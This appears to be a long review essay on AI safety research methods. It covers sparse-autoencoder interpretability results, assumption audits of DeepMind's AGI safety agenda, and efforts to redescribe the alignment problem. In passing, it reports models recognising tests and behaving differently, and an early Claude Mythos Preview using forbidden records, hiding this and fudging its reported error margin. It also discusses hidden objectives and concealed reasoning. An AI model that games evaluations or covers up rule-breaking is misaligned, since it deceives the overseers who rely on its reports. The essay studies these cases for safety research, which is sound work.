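It is still hard to say which premise failed, much as in the Duhem-Quine problem. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. They also suggested that accidental patterns may have their own features, in which case using fewer features would not protect against them. The researchers were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have been the better detector. They made SAE research a lower priority regardless, because they had a working detector that took fewer resources and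 outperformed the SAE-based one.

### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit probes, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. For each dataset, they picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on those features.

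They then imagined a practitioner who already has five standard methods, and asked whether adding SAE probes would help. The practitioner tries every method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and tests it on separate data. This prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average advantage when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. With deliberately wrong labels, where validation data can't guide the choice, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

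One feature that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". After the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64 and didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for the examples people had looked at, but didn't suggest that the feature was tied to English wording.

An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their basic SAE probes, which read only the last token of a text, beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use every token, as Anthropic had, the figure rose to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token, it fell to 8.7%. Someone who stopped at the second step would have reported a promising result. A baseline is a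 useful check on an assumption only if researchers work as hard on the baseline as on the method they favour, and they have little incentive to do so.

### DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further and gave up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's SAE work as a case study in what went wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well they rebuilt activations with few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and although the scores improved, nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant. The team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and would have learned faster from practical tasks.

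Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the change in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. He said things improved when the team stopped asking whether it was on the way to breaking a model down completely into parts and started asking what it could do with the technique. SAEs were quite good at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody understood, but they worked less well than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

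Nanda's favourite example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on existing tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that did and didn't describe a test. When they subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs had not produced anything better for this purpose, despite years of work aimed partly at finding cleaner directions of this kind.

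DeepMind's team now advises researchers to choose a practical task that tracks what they care about, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only when those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but should then look for a task that checks what they think they found. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. This is a fair warning against demanding quick results from all science, but a weaker defence of SAEs, because their supporters had promised practical benefits and the tests looked for some of them.

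### Known features and random directions

The probing tests showed that SAEs were less useful than people had hoped, but not whether their features were real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making artificial activations from features they chose themselves. Each activation had 100 numbers and mixed about 20 of the 3,200 features. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, neither of which anyone knows for a real model.

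In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. So it was possible to recover the features, at least when they were equally common, but a good reconstruction score did not show which SAEs had done so.

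Real models have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. A third version let the decoder's directions change, but only while they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). These are the results for one common design on a small Gemma model:

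| Version | Variation explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test checks whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The nearly random version did as well on this test as the fully trained one, and its features were almost as easy to describe. These results weaken the case for treating such scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

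However, the comparison doesn't fully support its headline claim that the baselines match trained SAEs. It takes the best handicapped version for each measure, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all of them. "Nearly random" also overstates the handicap. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the handicapped features could still learn quite a lot. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right.

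Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six standard tests and found that two could give an SAE a worse score the longer it trained. He also trained four similar SAEs three times each, from different random starting points, and on several measures a different SAE scored best each time. Researchers may therefore have celebrated small improvements that were noise and missed some that were real. The most reliable test he found was adapted from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

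### What SAEs can still do

Defenders of SAEs can accept nearly all of this and still object that most of the tests gave SAEs a job that suits probes. Unlike a probe, which finds what its makers have labelled, an SAE may find something nobody thought to label. While preparing its own harmful-intent test, DeepMind's team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe that went on to win. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose similar flaws, but only if somebody thinks to check for them.

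Researchers have also used SAEs to investigate models that misbehave. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) builds on earlier OpenAI work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it misbehave more widely. The earlier work compared a model before and after such training and picked out the features that had changed most.

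The most interesting uses of sparse autoencoders in 2026 come from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without saying so. It also reported a wider margin of error than it needed, to avoid suspicion. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-up. None of these features was active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic concluded that it had probably seen the answer by accident.

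The features added little about the cover-up, since the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight." The conclusion about the accident is more valuable, because the text alone couldn't establish it. But it relies on the SAE having a feature for the relevant intention, and SAEs have gaps that are hard to predict. Anthropic also had trouble using features to explain how later training had changed the model's behaviour. In some cases it found the cause with a very simple method, searching the training data for key phrases.

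Improved versions have helped somewhat. Smith and colleagues were hopeful about Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, though they were among the three designs that did badly on artificial data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend could have been chance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs valuable for studying safety-related behaviour but unwieldy, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation first. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at telling turns apart (74% accuracy against 95%).

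SAEs now have a competitor even for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They tested the method on a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden objective. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, AI agents using the method worked out the objective without seeing the model's training data, while agents using SAEs failed. The descriptions sometimes include plainly false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check important conclusions by other means.

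## Auditing an agenda's assumptions

An assumption audit is a systematic way to list and test the premises an agenda depends on. The auditors write down the agenda's conclusion, list what must be true for it to follow, and rate each premise by how much depends on it and how well the evidence supports it. For each important premise with weak support, they choose a warning sign and plan what to do if the premise fails. Intelligence analysts, business strategists and military planners all use versions of this procedure. Google DeepMind published something close to an audit of its own safety agenda in April 2025, and enough has happened since then to check it.

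### From the conclusion to a plan for failure

A vague conclusion makes premises hard to find. "Our training makes models more honest" requires assuming much less than "operators can rely on the model about things they can't check", the conclusion of the invented honesty agenda.

Intelligence analysts call the next stage a key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND pilot review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper built around one. The CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, they gave the evidence for and against it, noted what they didn't know, and worked out what would follow if it was wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. That question suits AI research, where a premise about what models can't do may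 stop being true within a few months.

Some assumptions are only consequences of others. Arena and Mayer (2014), in *Identifying Acquisition Framing Assumptions Through Structured Deliberation*, give the example of the F-35 fighter. Its planners wrongly assumed that engineering and production could overlap heavily and that testing would be more efficient than in the past. Both beliefs came from deeper assumptions that the technology was mature and that the competition prototype was representative of the production aircraft. Arena and Mayer recommend tracking only three to five deeper assumptions. They also want participants to write down ideas alone before the discussion, because people produce fewer ideas while listening to others, and groups tend to neglect what only one or two members know.

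For the rating stage, Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing with Jim Emshoff. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, the organisers form groups of six to eight people who get on well, with different knowledge and outlooks from group to group. Each group drops any assumption whose opposite, if true, would make no real difference, and places the rest on a chart of importance against certainty. The groups then present their charts to each other, argue about the differences, and turn whatever they can't settle into research questions.

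Assumption-based planning goes furthest in preparing for failure. RAND developed it for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, have planners look for plausible events that would break an important assumption within the period the plan covers. The planners then define three things:

- A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
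- A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, or to make an unwelcome one fail.
- A hedging action prepares the organisation for the assumption's failure. To find one, planners invent a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, and plan again from there.

Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost must be unambiguous and not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. They had human adversaries in mind, but a model that detects a safety test could mislead its developers in the same way.

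An audit of the honesty agenda might include these entries:

| Premise | Importance | Support | Warning sign | Plan if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training teaches the model to report its beliefs, and not what labellers approve | High | Weak | The model repeats a labeller's mistake although its own notes contain the right answer | Stop relying on answers that nobody can check |
| Honesty on questions people can check carries over to the rest | High | Weak | The model becomes less honest as checking takes more effort | Restrict it to questions that experts could check |
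| Labellers rarely make careless mistakes | Low | Weak | None needed | None needed |

### DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes five core assumptions, with evidence for each, but its opening summary lists only four. The summary omits the assumption that developers will keep building AI within the current paradigm, even though DeepMind's researchers say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach if another paradigm replaced it.

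The researchers use "the current paradigm" to mean learning and search with ever more computing power and data, together with better algorithms. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The researchers cited an analysis of power supplies, chips, data and processing delays that found a run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power feasible by 2030. They also knew of no mature alternative to the paradigm. If progress within it stalled, much of the research would no longer be relevant, but the danger would shrink too. A new paradigm would be worse than a stall, because many of the plans might not apply to it.

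The assumption has held so far. The leading models of December 2026 still come from large-scale training, and Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. However, this isn't a severe test, because the definition is broad enough to include agents, tools and extra computation while a model is answering. The researchers' two examples of what would break the assumption are systems that barely learn and emulations of human brains.

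DeepMind's researchers also assume that AI progress won't stop at human level. They point out that AI has outperformed humans at Go and at predicting protein structures, and that the best chess program was rated 3643, while the highest human rating ever was 2882. They found no principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best humans. If it did stop there, the agenda would have much less need for amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided.

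The evidence for this assumption is now much stronger. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove since 1859. The same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. AI is still below human level at some tasks, but the assumption requires only that human level isn't a limit.

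DeepMind's researchers assume that the timeline to powerful AI is uncertain. They considered it plausible that by 2030 an AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their main evidence for uncertainty is that forecasts differ and change over time. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The agenda therefore favours "anytime" measures, which developers can quickly add to existing training. If powerful AI were decades away, this focus would have a drawback, because slower theoretical research might offer greater safety.

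Events can hardly refute a claim that AI timelines are uncertain, but they can narrow the range of plausible dates. In November 2026, everyone who wrote the AI Futures Project's forecast update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even someone who thinks 2027 is too early has more reason than in 2025 to want measures that are ready at short notice.

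### Accelerating improvement

DeepMind's researchers also think it plausible that AI systems could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI systems and so speed it up further. They use a simple growth model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. The effort is then I = cA, and so

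dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β + 1)

Growth keeps accelerating if the last exponent is above 1, which happens when r = λ/β is above 1. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about an eighth less time than the one before if r = 1.2, and about an eighth longer if r = 0.83.

That lower figure is the estimate for computer chess, the field with the best data, and has a standard error of 0.15. The typical estimate in four other fields was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and any increase in hardware, which biases them downward.

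This assumption can fail without much harm to the agenda. If AI research doesn't accelerate, safety researchers have more time. If it does, they will need AI systems to do a growing share of their own work, and the agenda allows for that.

The evidence from DeepMind itself is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

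Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may contribute a lot to each advance while the overall pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer results, or using the term loosely. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, though the steady index doesn't show how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Acceleration remains plausible, which is all the agenda assumes.

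### Continuity and a premise outside the list

The last of the five assumptions is approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Under this assumption, progress could still be rapid in calendar time. DeepMind's researchers cite work that predicted average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold. They also searched for individual tasks on which performance leapt from chance level to above 90%, and found only a few. The two they give as examples involved roughly tenfold or larger increases in computing power.

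Continuity is the agenda's main basis for the view that researchers can test their methods and discover flawed assumptions as they go, and can leave superintelligence for later. Without continuity, safety measures would have to work on systems far more capable than any researchers had been able to study.

Progress in mathematics might look like a jump. An analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a year. But this was one field, and outsiders don't know how much computing power or automated research produced the change. DeepMind's steady index supports continuity, but an index inside one company is a poor signpost for everyone else. The agenda allows for jumps that are "not too large", "not too frequent" and "not too general", but gives no figures for the last two, so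 two people could look at the same year of progress and disagree about whether the assumption had failed.

The agenda plans to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. This relies on another important premise, stated elsewhere in the document, that such capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralized developers. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that this may stop being true. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Someone DeepMind refuses may therefore only have to wait for downloadable models to catch up. A delay still helps if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, but this premise is at least as fragile as any of the five on the list.

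### Checklists and ratings for the whole field

Adam Shimi's Conjecture post, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, lists premises for alignment researchers to keep questioning. Besides the three already described, it covers the premises that researchers can experiment directly on the thing they worry about, that a system's present behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour, and that a system responds to interventions in simple, predictable ways. The list is most useful where Shimi explains how the failure of one premise undermines another. If nobody can limit the damage from a first failure, trial and error becomes unsafe, so waiting to experiment on the real system is no longer a sensible plan.

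Shimi also says what researchers should do about a doubtful premise, using the example of a limit on an AI's capabilities. They can find a solution that works without the limit, show that a low enough limit exists, or enforce one. He objects to assuming a limit merely because it makes a proof possible.

His list also exposes a gap in the argument from continuity. DeepMind's researchers infer from gradual progress that they can learn by testing. But a small increase in capability could still cause a large and irreversible harm if it lets a system get around its safeguards. They reply in part that the worst harms require complex plans, which depend on reliable performance, and they don't expect that reliability to appear in a single step. This makes the inference more reasonable, but it is another premise, which an auditor should list separately.

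Another approach is to count how many agendas address each supposed problem. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses thirteen problems from one view of the field, based on a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. It matches 29 agendas to the problem that goals learned in training may fail to carry over to new situations, 26 to the problem that a superintelligence could fool human supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. No agenda addresses the worry that any plan sufficient to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

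These counts show where a mistaken premise would affect the most work. For example, the dispute over whether language models have made human values easier to specify affects up to 24 agendas. But an agenda may have several justifications, so it may still be justified if one of them fails. The counts also can't reveal a problem missing from the list of thirteen.

Company safety frameworks, which describe how developers intend to manage catastrophic risks, rest on assumptions too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

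The ratings mainly measure commitments, but several criteria resemble the later stages of an audit. These criteria cover how much risk a company will accept, what measurement would show that a model was becoming dangerous, and what protections must then be in place. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Stelling and colleagues caution that their scoring involves judgement and covers what companies promise in the documents, which may differ from what they do. A company could examine its assumptions carefully in private and still get a low score.

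### Evidence that audits help

Nobody has shown that assumption audits produce better research agendas, and the evidence from other fields is thin. Dewar and colleagues conceded that short-term results can't prove a planning method's worth, and that following a plan for years can't either unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They proposed asking whether planners found the method useful, and reported that Army planners did, but this is a weak test of whether it improved their decisions. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) set a higher standard for intelligence work, calling for evidence that a technique performs well in conditions close to those analysts face.

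RAND's pilot review didn't meet that standard, and Artner and colleagues didn't claim that it did. They read 63 intelligence publications, 18 of which showed signs of using at least one structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, and the few with an explicit assumptions check distinguished assumptions from conclusions especially clearly. But the analysts had chosen whether to use a technique, so better analysts or more suitable topics could explain the difference. The reviewers also didn't examine whether any of the papers turned out to be right.

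Many papers from the National Intelligence Council opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. In AI safety too, such a list can look like an audit without affecting the analysis.

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated twelve core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation. The key assumptions check wasn't among them, perhaps only because few people have studied it properly. He also found that working face to face made people less creative, which supports Arena and Mayer's advice to write lists alone first. In his survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third had never used any of the techniques. Analysts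 with training used them more, but time pressure made no detectable difference, although analysts often give it as their reason for avoiding the techniques.

Even Coulthart's favourable results should be read with caution. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, a controlled 2018 study, found that analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than colleagues without that training. A technique supported by respectable research can therefore still fail with the people it is meant for.

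The most encouraging trials come from business. The Ivey Business Journal's *Revisiting Strategic Assumptions* describes one in which two groups of start-ups learned the same four planning methods. Over twelve months, only one group also learned to identify, test and monitor the assumptions behind its decisions. In a trial of this kind with Italian start-ups, published by Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues in 2020, the founders with the extra training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. This is evidence that examining assumptions can improve decisions. But the founders tested their assumptions as well as listing them, and they could ask customers within weeks. An alignment researcher who lists the assumption that honesty will carry over to superhuman systems has no comparable way to check it.

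### What auditors can't see

An audit can include only the premises that somebody involved thinks of. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which introduces Dewar's book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Writing down familiar assumptions doesn't necessarily bring back the forgotten ones. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Mason argued that a good technique should also suggest new and better assumptions, which is harder than collecting existing ones.

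Rating assumptions can entrench a false belief that everyone in a group shares. In Mason and Mitroff's method, the group builds on the assumptions it rates as both important and certain, and reserves research for the uncertain ones. It will probably rate the shared belief as certain and never investigate it.

The heading above a list of assumptions also matters, because the list may cover only that subject. DeepMind's five assumptions are all about how AI will develop, because that is the subject of the section that lists them, and none is about whether the agenda's methods will work. Yet one of those methods, amplified oversight, relies on the premise that questions too hard for people to supervise can be broken into easier ones that they can supervise. DeepMind's researchers call this a hypothesis when they describe the method. A reader who treated the five assumptions as a complete list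 would miss it, though the researchers do recommend that a separate team try to prove such premises false.

Auditors can widen their search by inviting outsiders, comparing lists from groups with different training, or using prepared questions. Arena and Mayer provide questions about technology, management, the purpose of a programme, and its cost and schedule. They derived these four areas from military programmes that had already gone wrong, so the questions are better suited to finding familiar mistakes than new ones.

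## Describing the alignment problem in unfamiliar terms

An audit examines the sentences researchers already use to describe their agenda, so it can miss a premise built into the words themselves. One remedy is to describe the problem differently. Researchers can ban a key word and say what they meant by it, restate the problem in another discipline's concepts, or bring in people who never learned the field's way of talking. Banning a word takes a few minutes, while finding and working with outsiders can take months.

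### Banning a word

Yudkowsky described word-banning in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), naming it after a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it. To use it on an argument, people ban an important word and its synonyms, then restate their claims by describing what they expect to observe or what mechanism they have in mind. They can't invent a replacement word, because it could hide the same confusion.

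In Yudkowsky's example, two people argue over whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it. Both are right, so they have nothing left to argue about. The technique can also reveal disagreement between people who seem to agree. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that their expectations might conflict if they had to describe them without words like "computers" or "think". Revealing disagreement is the more important use for finding hidden assumptions, because people rarely examine a premise that everyone seems to accept.

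In the invented honesty agenda, the word to ban is "honest". Without it, one developer might say that labellers approve of the model's answers, and another that the answers match whatever information guides the model's other behaviour. Somebody who hears both descriptions will probably ask which one the training rewards.

Word-banning relies on people knowing what they mean by a word. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes the concept people think they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word. Many researchers would agree that AI safety covers any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or as a different subject. If asked to restate "AI safety" in other words, they would probably give the broad definition, so it helps to check their restatement against what they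 fund, publish and cite.

### Six problems under one name

Grietzer (2024), in *The problem with the word alignment*, did something similar for "alignment". He wrote the essay for the AI Objectives Institute, which works on directing AI towards human autonomy and flourishing. He separated six problems that at least some people call the alignment problem:

- preventing a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue goals of their own
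- making an AI's processing or reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at solving problems as its users or designers specify them
- making AI strengthen people's ability to run their own lives, and not erode it
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function
- making AI lead to good long-term outcomes for society

Anyone who treats one of these six problems as the core one needs a theory of how it relates to the other five, but can leave that theory unstated because all six are called "alignment." For example, many mainstream AI researchers count making models more reliable at their tasks as alignment work, while researchers worried about AI takeover often dismiss it as ordinary product improvement labeled as safety. Grietzer wanted both groups to say how they think progress on reliability affects the risk of takeover.

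He mainly criticized a view he called the Berkeley model, after work at the University of California, Berkeley in the late 2010s. It divides advanced AI into agents with a human utility function and agents motivated to take over or eliminate humanity. If those are the only possibilities, teaching AI human values is effectively both necessary to prevent takeover and sufficient for a good future.

Grietzer found three assumptions in this view. The first is that the method for giving an AI values doesn't depend on which values people choose, so engineers can solve the technical problem and leave the choice to others. But some values may be much easier to instil than others with a given training method. The second is that learning human values is the main bottleneck. Grietzer objected that people can be considerate to friends without knowing everything their friends care about, and that an AI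 could understand human values without caring about them. The third is that researchers can consider the AI apart from the markets and institutions that shape it. A company under pressure to maximize profit may build an AI that also maximizes profit.

A reader suspected that Grietzer was attacking a straw man, and the criticism seems partly fair for the second assumption. Grietzer's summary of the view says that an aligned AI *possesses* a human utility function, which would normally mean that it acts on human values. The view, so summarized, isn't undermined by the possibility that an AI might understand those values without acting on them. Grietzer also said that the Berkeley model no longer dominated technical research, although he thought it still influenced discussions of strategy.

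Other readers defended the word. One compared it to "ethics", a broad label that still tells people roughly what someone studies. Another pointed out that narrower terms, such as "interpretability", already exist for some of the six problems. These are good reasons to keep "alignment" as the name of a field, but they don't help much when someone says a technique "improves alignment", because that could be true of one problem and false of another.

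### Three concepts that can conflict

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, went further and argued that progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. They asked what researchers are trying to align, and what they are trying to align it to. They found three common answers:

| Concept | What should be aligned | What it should be aligned to |
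|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | Some outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced AI | Goals that don't involve a takeover |

A recommender system that maximizes clicks may be perfectly reliable by its developers' standards while making users addicted or polarized. Jha and colleagues' main example of a technical conflict is hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Reducing hallucination should benefit society by limiting misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which would make it more dangerous if it were trying to deceive its overseers.

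This example is weaker than it seems. Reducing hallucinations doesn't give a model worse goals, so by Jha and colleagues' own definition it doesn't make the model less aligned in the takeover sense. It makes the model more dangerous only if the model was already misaligned, and the same is true of almost any improvement in capability. Their example about visible reasoning is better. If developers train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, users see fewer offensive outputs, but the training may also teach the model to conceal its intentions, which would remove a warning sign.

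The strongest reply they consider is that such conflicts are rare in practice. They accept that some work helps on every count, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. They answer that anyone who claims conflicts are rare needs to argue for it, but so does anyone who claims conflicts are frequent, and they offer no measurements of how often conflicts happen. They do propose measurements, including how much the methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming. Nobody could have posed that question while "alignment" meant both reducing hallucination and preventing scheming.

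The paper isn't independent support for Grietzer's essay, since Jha's internal writings had inspired the essay.

### Philip Agre and the word "planning"

Restating a problem in another discipline's concepts takes longer than banning a word, because someone has to learn that discipline. Philip Agre finished a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) recalled that as a student he struggled to do anything original. Every topic led him to a few technical solutions that others had already explored, and he had no way to "defamiliarize those ideas".

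His best example is the word "planning". An influential 1960 book defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order of a sequence of operations. AI researchers then wrote programs in which a plan was something much narrower, a set of symbols that works like a computer program. Because they used the same word for both, the narrow theory was almost impossible to deny. When a critic said that people don't get through the day by planning, researchers heard the absurd claim that nothing gives human behaviour any order.

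Agre got away from AI's usual way of thinking partly by filling notebooks with detailed accounts of washing dishes and taking out the rubbish. When he named something he had noticed, such as "hassles" for the small troubles that recur in a routine, he began to notice it elsewhere. He also read philosophy and social theory, which made sense to him only when he stopped trying to read it as a specification for a machine. He took from Michel Foucault the idea that when two schools of thought are fighting, asking what they have in common can be more useful than asking which is right. This is one of the few techniques aimed directly at the premises that both sides of a dispute share. Agre concluded that AI research should start from routine activity in familiar surroundings rather than from problem-solving inside a mind.

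Agre's colleagues answered that if his ideas were so good, he should write programs that solved problems better than theirs. Agre thought this demand was unfair, because they would describe any program he wrote as having plans and call it nothing new. But they had a point, because if a new description never changes what anyone builds or tests, it is hard to tell whether it corrected a mistake. The demand is less reasonable when researchers claim to explain human thought, since a critic can show that such an explanation is wrong without having a better program.

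Agre and David Chapman built alternatives. One of their programs reassessed its situation at each moment instead of following a plan, and another played a video game in a similar way. Many researchers cited the work, and the approach became established. But Agre attributed some of this success to the US military's growing interest in autonomous battlefield robots, so it isn't clear evidence for his method of criticism.

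### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler's redescription came from engineering. In slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he described AI systems as products of "research and development" that perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it too. The result would be AI services that cover nearly everything people want done, including creating new services.

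Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a collection of services to question the assumption that a superintelligence would be a single mind-like agent. He thought the assumption came from humans and animals, which have to survive and learn as individuals. A translation system could surpass every human translator without wanting anything. AI could also improve very quickly through many separate tools, without any system rewriting itself. Agents would be one kind of product, and a dangerous one, but general intelligence doesn't require them. The argument also bears on the expected-utility premise, because a collection of competing services need not behave like one agent with one utility function.

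Critics mostly doubted that developers would keep the services separate and limited. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), objected that a service becomes harder to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Rohin Shah, in his summary of Drexler's report, noted that training one system on a whole task tends to work better than assembling a system from parts. Four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* found that the report had neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had taken the report to mean that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. A commenter on the post thought that AI was moving towards one huge unified system.

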